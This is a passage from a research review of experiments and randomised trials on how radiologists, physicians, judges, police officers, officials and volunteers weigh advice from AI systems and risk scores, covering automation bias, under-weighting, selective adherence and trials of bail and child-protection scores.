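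Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones, and at the end they still rated the drug as more effective for "high" patients (69.5 on a scale from 0 to 100) than for "low" ones (51). The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 27 of the 30 "high" patients got the drug and about 19 recovered. About 17 of the "low" patients got it and about 14 recovered. Anyone who counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right, but the whole difference came from how many patients were treated. Comparing only the treated patients reveals the error, because 70% of them recovered in both groups.

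The average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. That may be why the 69.5 rating is so close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. The false label also reduced recoveries. Withholding the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the average physician lost about seven recoveries among the "low" patients and fewer than two among the "high" ones.

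In the second experiment, the drug helped no one, but the physicians failed to notice this and again trusted the labels.

It is less clear that AI contributed much to this mistake, because the experiments had no comparison group that got the same labels from another source. In an earlier experiment by the same team, internet volunteers made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not explicitly presented as an AI's work. In the first physician experiment, neither attitudes to AI nor ratings of this AI's reliability predicted how often physicians gave the drug. The disease was also fictional and the patients had no history, so the physicians had no other information to use and were right to start with the label, but they failed to drop it later.

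### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues used real chest X-rays and unaltered AI predictions. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and gave them cases drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI, an academic model, estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The radiologists could sometimes also see the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

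The researchers randomised whether radiologists saw the AI's prediction, the patient's history, both or neither alongside the X-ray. Some radiologists read different patients under each condition. Others read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier prediction. A third group read each case without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers measure how much the prediction changed a radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

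Judged against the assessments of an expert panel, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was close to zero because gains and losses nearly cancelled. Seeing the AI's output moved the radiologist's estimate 9.5 percentage points closer to the right answer in about a quarter of readings, and 3 to 4 points further away in the rest. It improved estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when the AI was unsure.

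To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own reading and to the AI's. A perfect reasoner who allowed for any overlap between the two would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's 0.26. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. In the earlier example, where the doctor's estimate was 30% and the tool's was 60%, these weights give a final estimate of 48%. Bayes' rule gives 85% if the readings were independent and 60% if the doctor's reading added nothing.

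The harm comes from radiologists counting the same evidence twice, not from giving the AI's prediction too little weight. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray leads the AI to estimate a 40% chance of a condition, but the radiologist has already noticed the shadow and judged it harmless. The prediction adds little new information, yet the radiologist treats it as fresh evidence of disease and raises the estimate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

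Low stated trust doesn't seem to explain why the radiologists gave the AI little weight. They had seen figures on its accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% described it as inaccurate.

### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's reading with their own, a hospital might do better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues worked out a rule for assigning each case, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. The rule accounts for both the harm of errors and the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 a patient.

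The detailed results are for one condition, airspace opacity, which is a cloudy area in the lungs. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI decides almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, people take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they work without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who had its help. When the AI was unsure, the radiologist did better without its help. Seeing the prediction also slowed radiologists by about 4%.

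The conclusion that cases should go to a radiologist or to AI, but rarely to both, therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, the same calculation would assign many more cases to a radiologist working with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or longer experience could correct these mistakes.

The rule is also based on average behaviour, but 48% of the radiologists improved with AI help, and a hospital that could identify them in advance might reasonably let them keep using it. The calculation treats each condition separately, while a real chest X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment, but radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the easy cases may start to expect disease.

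### What ignoring a strong tool could cost

The radiologists' AI was only somewhat better than the average participant. Newer systems can outperform doctors by much more, at least in simulations, so ignoring their advice can do more harm. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel that questions the patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

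A physician who always ignored this system's answer would get 47 fewer diagnoses right in every 100 hard cases than one who always followed it, and 33 fewer in every 100 emergency cases. A physician who tossed a coin to choose between their own answer and the system's would get about 60 of the 100 hard cases right, still 23 fewer than by always following the system.

None of these figures comes from physicians using the system, so they show how much physicians could lose by overriding it, but not how much they would. The physicians were also a weak comparison for the hardest cases, since specialists or teams would normally handle such patients, as Park Jeong-min's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) notes. The system succeeded in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish what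 would happen to patients. According to Park's report, Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Sánchez reviews an older trial that did give doctors the model. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. Some may have rejected its correct answers, which would clearly be under-trust, but others may have asked poor questions or hardly consulted it, which might not be.

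### Why radiology shows both errors

The same habits can produce the results of both the aneurysm study and the chest X-ray study, although the two seem to contradict each other. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and the AI gives each of two patients a 90% probability of having it. A radiologist uses the average weights from the chest X-ray study, the AI's and the radiologist's readings are independent, and the radiologist orders a follow-up whenever the final estimate is above 33%. That cut-off fits the typical radiologist in the chest X-ray study, who treated a needless follow-up as half as bad as a missed case.

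The first patient is healthy, and the radiologist alone would have put the risk of disease at 15%. The AI's false alarm raises that estimate to 41%, and the patient gets a needless follow-up. The second patient is ill, but the radiologist alone would have put the risk at 5%. The AI's correct warning raises the estimate only to 19%, and the radiologist misses the disease.

An experimenter who looked only at the AI's false alarms would conclude that a radiologist had automation bias. One who averaged over all the AI's predictions would find that the same radiologist gave them too little weight.

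A perfect reasoner who gave the AI's evidence full weight would have estimated 93% for the first patient, and so would also have followed the false alarm. Poor accuracy on cases with wrong advice therefore does not by itself prove over-trust. Evidence of over-trust is stronger when doctors abandon a judgment that the case itself supports, as the junior residents did when they played down cancers whose features the written report described.

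Differences between the participants probably matter too. In the aneurysm study and the Turkish one, wrong advice did most of its damage among residents. The chest X-ray study recruited working radiologists, and their experience didn't reliably predict who would benefit from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work on their data, which found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more.

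The form of the advice may also matter. A coloured mark on an artery shows a reader where to look and suggests that something is there, while a list of probabilities leaves the reader freer to form their own view. None of these experiments compared the two forms directly.

### Planted errors, invented cases and real patients

Real tools rarely give wrong advice as often as these experiments did. The researchers gave wrong advice on 30% of the mammograms, half the brain scans and half the ChatGPT cases shown to the misled physicians. This makes the overall loss of accuracy larger than it would be in a clinic. The junior residents in Turkey were right in about 61% of cases when half the estimates were wrong. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong in one case in 20, they would be right in about 76%, less than two percentage points below their score with sound advice.

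People who keep seeing errors can become wary, so a tool that seldom fails may be more persuasive when it does fail. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 94 radiographers and radiography students, who take X-rays and are not doctors. Their trust in the AI fell during the study. The AI had done well on its laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations, and nobody had planted the nine errors. An agency that moves a tool to a new setting could face similar error rates without knowing it.

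A model's own mistakes can mislead specialists as badly as mistakes planted by researchers. In the 2020 study *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, pathologists working alone classified the more difficult tumours correctly 76% of the time. With the model's help, they were correct 95% of the time when the model was right and 31% when it was wrong. On easier tumours, they were correct 92% of the time alone, 98% when the model was right and 65% when it was wrong. Part of each drop may be due to the images themselves, since images the model misclassifies may also be harder for people.

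Invented cases have a different weakness, which is that doctors can't check them as they would real ones. The Turkish residents read descriptions of scans rather than seeing images, and the physicians in Pakistan had no patient to examine. In a hospital, either group could have looked again or asked a colleague, which might have caught some of the errors.

Mistakes in these experiments could not harm patients, so participants may have taken less care. The chest X-ray study offers some reassurance, because its radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients, and a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. But participants also faced no threat of a lawsuit. That threat was a reason to defer to the software for the two radiologists in Munich who said they would feel obliged to follow up any marked finding, so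 doctors may follow up false alarms more often at work than in a study.

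## Experiments with judges, officials and lay volunteers

Experiments with judges mostly measure whether a risk score changes their decisions, and for which defendants, because researchers have no correct sentence to compare those decisions with.

### A risk score and a defendant's poverty

For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read a detailed pre-sentence report on a man convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. The researchers randomly assigned each judge one of four versions of the report. In two, the man was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version of each pair included risk assessment information,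 and the rest of the file was the same.

Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a digest with long extracts from the paper, gives the results:

| Chance of jail or prison | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer man than the wealthier one without the risk information, but harsher towards him with it. If a court saw equal numbers of each kind of defendant, it would lock up about 53% of them with or without the information, so anyone who tracked only that rate would conclude that the tool had made no difference.

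Skeem and her colleagues think the information changed how the judges viewed poverty. Poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another, and a risk score draws attention to the future. This explanation fits the results better than selective adherence. If judges had believed the score for the labourer and ignored it for the technician, they would have kept jailing the technician as often as before, but his chance of jail or prison fell by 15 points.

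The reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it. The researchers had tentatively expected poverty to have the same effect with or without the score, and an even split would put only about 85 judges in each group. They also deliberately chose a borderline case, because irrelevant details can matter most there, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a courtroom, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved. The experiment can't show whether judges trusted the score too much or too little, since nobody can say which of the four rates was right.

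### Volunteers who predicted re-arrest

Much of the early evidence on risk scores comes from paid internet volunteers. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 of them to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each volunteer read 25 short profiles drawn from 500 real cases. All 500 defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether each one had missed court or been arrested again. Some volunteers also saw a score from a model the researchers built to resemble the tools courts use. The model ignored race and gender, but the profiles stated both because judges see them too.

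Volunteers earned points for each prediction:

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if not, so an answer of 50% always earns 0.75. Volunteers without the model's advice averaged 0.756, barely above that. Those with it averaged 0.786 and the model alone 0.807, so the advice closed about three-fifths of the gap between the volunteers and the model. About 30% of the released defendants in the full dataset missed court or were arrested, and at that rate answering "30%" every time would earn about 0.79.

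The score also influenced predictions about Black and white defendants differently. When it was higher than the estimates of volunteers who hadn't seen it, volunteers who had seen it gave it an average weight of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, the weights were almost equal (0.61 and 0.60). Scores that pushed estimates up raised them by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. Chance could explain this small gap, though it became statistically significant when Green and Chen analysed each prediction separately.

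Volunteers reacted partly to race itself and partly to features such as earlier convictions, which the model had already taken into account. The same kind of double counting hurt the radiologists reading chest X-rays. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this, because the advice closed nearly the same share of the accuracy gap for Black defendants (59%) as for white defendants (60%).

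Volunteers also judged their own performance poorly. The more confident they were, the worse they did. Their ratings of the model's accuracy bore no relation to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. However, they had little evidence for those ratings, because the cases were few, the outcomes were uncertain and nobody told them what the outcomes were.

In another volunteer experiment from 2019, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This seems to show much weaker reliance, but participants had no reason to change predictions that already matched the advice. If the advice had contradicted the first prediction in 20 cases out of 100, seven changes would amount to about a third of the disagreements.

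### Police officers who trusted advice they agreed with

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how 124 Dutch police officers respond to advice that goes against their own judgment. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and decided where to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI, modelled on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from interviews with officers which location most would favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expected the thieves to head for the motorway in a fast car.

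Officers rated their trust in the recommendations on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 for recommendations that matched this professional judgment, 4.7 for conflicting recommendations without an explanation, and 5.0 for conflicting recommendations with one. The difference between matching and conflicting recommendations was statistically significant, but the effect of adding an explanation was not.

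The researchers call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already thinks. Yet some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose an officer picks the right route 80% of the time and an independent tool does so 70% of the time. The tool is then right in about 90% of the cases where they agree and about 37% of those where they disagree. The officer would be wrong to trust both kinds of advice equally, and a gap of less than one point on a seven-point scale is too small to call stubbornness. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers discounted the unwelcome advice too much.

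Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, though the evidence for this only just reached statistical significance. Reliance probably doesn't explain all of that link, because an officer sent to the motorway may have been going there anyway. The researchers included a group without AI advice but dropped it from the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses.

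Selten and colleagues conclude that a person can catch a tool's mistake when it conflicts with what they know, but will tend to accept it when it matches their own prejudice. And a tool that developers have carefully corrected for bias will produce the advice that a biased user finds least believable. This conclusion holds even if the officers were behaving sensibly.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

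Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for this problem in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence in the file. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

In the first experiment, 605 citizens followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias. That conclusion depends on defining the bias as deferring more to machines than to experts. The comparison would not show whether people gave too much weight to both.

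The second experiment, with 904 citizens, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert as when it came from the algorithm. Using the algorithm therefore neither caused the prejudice nor removed it, which weakens the hope that a neutral tool will make decisions neutral.

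The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more wary.

Selective adherence matters because an agency can check both its tool and its staff and still miss it. Suppose a tool issues 100 high-risk warnings about people in a stereotyped group and 100 about everyone else, and 70 of each 100 are right. An official who cannot tell right warnings from wrong ones follows 90 of the warnings about the stereotyped group and 50 of the others.

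| | Stereotyped group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong warnings followed | 27 | 15 |
| Right warnings rejected | 7 | 35 |

Members of the stereotyped group face 27 needless interventions instead of 15, while the official dismisses 35 real risks among everyone else. If these were warnings about child abuse, dismissing real risks could be the deadlier error. The imbalance doesn't show in the overall figures, because the official follows 70% of the warnings and 70% of the warnings are right. The tool is also equally accurate for both groups. To see the imbalance, the agency would have to calculate the official's error rates for each group separately. Telling the official to trust the tool less would not correct it.

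### What legal professionals say and what they do

People's stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they will use it. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law, including some judges. Respondents expressed scepticism about algorithms, then made decisions in three hypothetical situations with advice from an algorithm or a person.

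When participants forecast whether someone would reoffend, they used an algorithm's advice more than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When they decided whether to issue a warrant, they relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. When they decided the length of a sentence, they gave an algorithm's advice as much weight as a judge's, but preferred to follow a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer. Courts already use risk scores and facial recognition, but software that recommends a specific sentence was still a prospect at the time.

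Kennedy and colleagues conclude that these professionals don't show algorithm aversion, at least compared with their attitude to human advice. That doesn't settle whether they trusted the algorithms too much. Eyewitnesses and anonymous informants are often wrong, so preferring a face-matching program to either may be sensible or a serious mistake, depending on how accurate the program is. The survey also ended in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show how the same people would treat a language model.

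### A language model in Pakistan's trial courts

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with JudgeGPT, an assistant for judges that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 working trial judges to three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and a course on how to use it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

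The specific course consisted of six 90-minute lectures, with exercises in checking sources and spotting invented citations. Judges who took it used the assistant about four times as much as those who took the general course. They also asked more often for help with improving a text and less often for answers to open-ended legal questions. A judge can quickly see whether a paragraph reads better, but has to do legal research to find out whether an account of the law is correct. Judges can avoid over-trust by choosing what to ask, but most laboratory experiments don't allow this because the researchers decide when the advice appears.

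Courts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. The quality of written judgments rose slightly, based on GPT's comparisons of each judge's opinions from before and after the course. Two Pakistani lawyers, who didn't know which opinions were which, agreed with GPT's choice about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

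These results make a collapse in quality unlikely, but they reveal little about how judges respond to a wrong answer. Nobody planted errors in JudgeGPT's output. Researchers did so in the experiment with physicians in Pakistan, who followed bad advice despite having taken a 20-hour AI course. An appeal also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and a litigant without a good lawyer may not notice that a judgment rests on a misreading of a statute.

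### How far volunteers can stand in for judges

A volunteer who predicts re-arrest does only part of a judge's job, which also includes deciding how much risk to accept and how much to punish. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), a study of internet volunteers, treats the difference between predicting re-arrest and deciding to incarcerate as a separate research question.

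Volunteers also work with tidier information than judges do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory profiles contain only facts relevant to the risk, set out the same way each time, while a judge has to pick them out of police reports, victims' statements and loosely written clinical assessments. Some experiments also told volunteers after each answer whether they had been right. This feedback improved their accuracy, but judges almost never get it in court. A score might help judges more than volunteers because judges' files are so messy, or less because those files contain useful facts that the score leaves out.

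However, professional training doesn't remove anchoring or confirmation bias. Judges have shown both in other experiments with written cases, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. Volunteer studies are therefore a cheap way to find errors worth looking for in court, which is all Green and Chen claim for theirs. The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Green and Chen's volunteers gave the score an average weight of 0.61, but they had no caseload, no reputation to protect and a bonus of at most two dollars.

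The Dutch teacher experiments come closest to comparing citizens with civil servants directly, because the design was the same for both groups. Only the citizens showed selective adherence. But the civil servants took part later, after the benefits scandal, so the difference may have come from their profession or from news of the scandal.

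## Randomised trials in courts and child protection

Researchers have also tested risk scores on real decisions by randomly choosing which cases came with a score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a bail score changed some decisions but didn't measurably improve them. In two child-protection agencies, children seem to have fared better when staff had a score.

### The Dane County bail trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a random half of Dane County's first hearings came with a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor bail tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

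| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without, a difference of about one case in 18. The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups, because the printout increased its use in some cases and reduced it in others. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge set it 52% of the time with the printout and 43% without. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail 11% of the time with the printout and 15% without.

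### Comparing errors that nobody can see

Whether the decisions got better depends partly on how the defendants who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which nobody knows. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this selective labels problem with the method explained earlier. Chance put about the same share of would-be offenders in each group, so any fall in misses (signature bonds followed by an arrest for a new crime) comes with an equal rise in correct cash bail. The change in total cash bail then gives the change in needless cash bail:

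change in needless cash bail = change in total cash bail + change in misses

In Dane County, the judge set cash bail only 0.4 percentage points more often with the printout than without it, so misses and needless cash bail had to rise or fall almost together. If the printout had cut misses by 2 points, for example, correct cash bail would have risen by 2 points and needless cash bail would have fallen by 1.6.

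The argument fails if a printout in one case affects the judge's decision in another. A judge who learned from the printouts to look for missed court dates might start doing so in every case, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce this risk, but that can't rule out that a judge learned from the printouts.

### What the judge gained from the score

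The printout made no statistically significant difference to misses, needless cash bail or total errors, either overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. There was also no clear evidence that it made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial was a weak test of whether the judge used the advice well. A rough calculation from the number of cases suggests that chance alone could move the difference in error rates by six or seven points either way. Agreement with the PSA rose by only 5.6 points, so even if every extra agreement had corrected a mistake, the improvement might not have been statistically significant.

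The researchers also asked how the PSA would have done by itself. No experiment tested this, but the comparison depends only on cases where the judge and the PSA disagreed, and most of those outcomes are known. Among the cases without a printout, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show what they did next. Another 89 people got cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, and it is unknown what they would have done if released.

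If a quarter of the 195 were arrested again, the rate in the whole dataset, following the PSA would have prevented about 49 misses and added about 146 needless cash bails. It would also have spared the other 89 people cash bail. On that assumption, following the PSA would have led to 8 more errors than the judge made if none of the 89 would have offended, and 186 more if all of them would have.

The researchers' full analysis supports this. The PSA alone would have produced clearly more needless cash bail than the judge did, with no clear difference in misses. Its total error rate was significantly higher for non-white defendants. Across all defendants, the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

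They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and it too would have set much more needless cash bail than the judge. The model is now old and was given none of the police officer's account, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

All of the interim data came from one judge. A judge who ignored every printout would make even an accurate score look useless. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) addresses this problem by simulating how judges who respond differently to the score might have decided the same cases.

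### The final results

The county's first-year results had already shown a mild shift towards the PSA (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The effect on consistency was stronger, with the type and amount of bail varying less from case to case when the printout was available. More consistent decisions may be fairer, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

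*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which covers all 30 months of the trial. The court commissioners who decide bail at these hearings again moved modestly towards the PSA. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

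The printout made no significant difference to other outcomes, including new arrests or citations, missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness. There was a new arrest or citation before the case ended in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it.

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The first is that the PSA didn't sort people well in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. That comparison leaves out people who stayed in jail until their case ended, so it may understate how well the score works. But if the score was that weak, a commissioner who gave it little weight was right to do so, and a low rate of agreement is not a sign of under-trust.

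The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Among people who scored 5, the printout led to cash bail for 13 more in every 100. If the 5% figure holds for them, the extra cash bail prevented misbehaviour by fewer than one person in every 100. Even a perfect score could have done little better if the bail decision has so little effect.

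Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have been arrested after a signature bond, even if they would also have been arrested after cash bail. In *Triage Score*, some of the same researchers now propose a different kind of score, which would compare what a person is likely to do under each decision. This would separate crimes that bail could prevent from those it couldn't.

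### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* draws on a sister trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from documents alone, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They were much harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge had been more lenient than it. The Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it.

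Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County. But here the score made judges more lenient, and they released 24% of people without cash bail instead of 18%. A score's effect on how many people face cash bail therefore depends heavily on how strict the judges were before they had it.

The PSA also seems to have contained information that the Utah judges had missed. Among people released by judges who hadn't seen it, 9.8% of those whose PSA result also supported release were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.4% of the others. To benefit from that information, judges would still have to use the PSA in the right cases.

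### A child-protection score in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Three or four teams meet there each weekday morning to review calls to the child protection hotline. Each team has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. They read the caller's account aloud, look up the family's records and talk until they all agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30% of cases.

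The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal from home within two years. It draws on several hundred facts about the household, and most of its predictive power comes from past contact with child protection. It doesn't use the new allegation, so a child with no such history may get a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Before the trial, staff practised on examples like this so that they wouldn't decide on the score alone.

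The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Households were randomly assigned to have their scores shown or hidden, and they stayed in the same group if they were referred again. The teams could ignore the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The main result was a small fall (0.05 standard deviations) in an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect (*p* = 0.046). The share of children in the top 1% of the index, those with the worst records, fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, though the researchers hadn't registered that test in advance.

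The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. All six kinds of visit that the researchers had named before the trial became less common. However, they had not specified how to combine the six, and a simple count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (*p* = 0.10). Neither removals from home nor new reports about the same children changed significantly. When a fault hid scores that the team should have seen, the children did no better than those in the group without scores, which supports the main finding.

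### Better choices without following the score

Having the score didn't lead the teams to investigate more families or to shift their investigations towards children with high scores. The chance of an investigation was about the same in both groups at every score. A researcher who measured reliance by how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

But they did choose different children, as Grimon and Mills show with reasoning much like that of the bail trial. The two groups of children faced the same risk before the call, so if the uninvestigated children in one group were safer than those in the other, the investigated children in that group must have been in more danger. With the score, uninvestigated children did slightly better on the harm index, by 0.06 standard deviations (significant only at the 10% level). Investigators also found injuries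 on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score, although they didn't use the score in their own work.

The change was most striking at the top of the scale. Uninvestigated children who would have scored 20 ended up about 0.6 standard deviations above the average for harm without the tool, compared with about 0.1 with it. The teams still left many of these children uninvestigated, but they seem to have become better at picking out the ones who were safe.

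Grimon and Mills think the score helped the teams ask what had changed in the family. A high score often reflects a long history, and another investigation may add little. Among the children with the top score, 30% had already had an investigation in the past year. When teams had the score, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and also more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

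That account is plausible, but a few extra words in the notes are weak evidence for it. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded the teams to think about the family's past. Still, supervisors interviewed at the end correctly recalled that the tool summarised family history and did not measure every future danger, which is enough to give them a good idea of when to set the score aside.

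The trial also found a possible benefit for Black children. Without the score, Black children of below-average predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the score, the gap nearly disappeared. The whole sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

### What the score might have done alone

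State law didn't allow the agency to choose which children to investigate by score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had done so. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score each child would have had, and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%.

Where this rule and the teams agreed, the outcome is known. If a team had investigated a child who would not have been investigated under the rule, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This assumption favours the rule. If the rule would have led to an investigation that the team did not carry out, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm the child actually suffered, and tried a range of values for that benefit.

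Even with this generous treatment, the rule did no better than teams with the score, unless investigations help children by an implausibly large amount. The teams did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the score together probably did better than either alone. The evidence that the combination beat people alone is stronger than the evidence that it beat the score alone.

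The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm among them any further. But the rule is easy to outperform because it cannot use what the caller said. Comparing the teams with a tool that could also read the caller's account would be a much harder test of whether people still improve the decisions.

### Two other child-protection trials

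*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some cases came with a risk score alongside the usual records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

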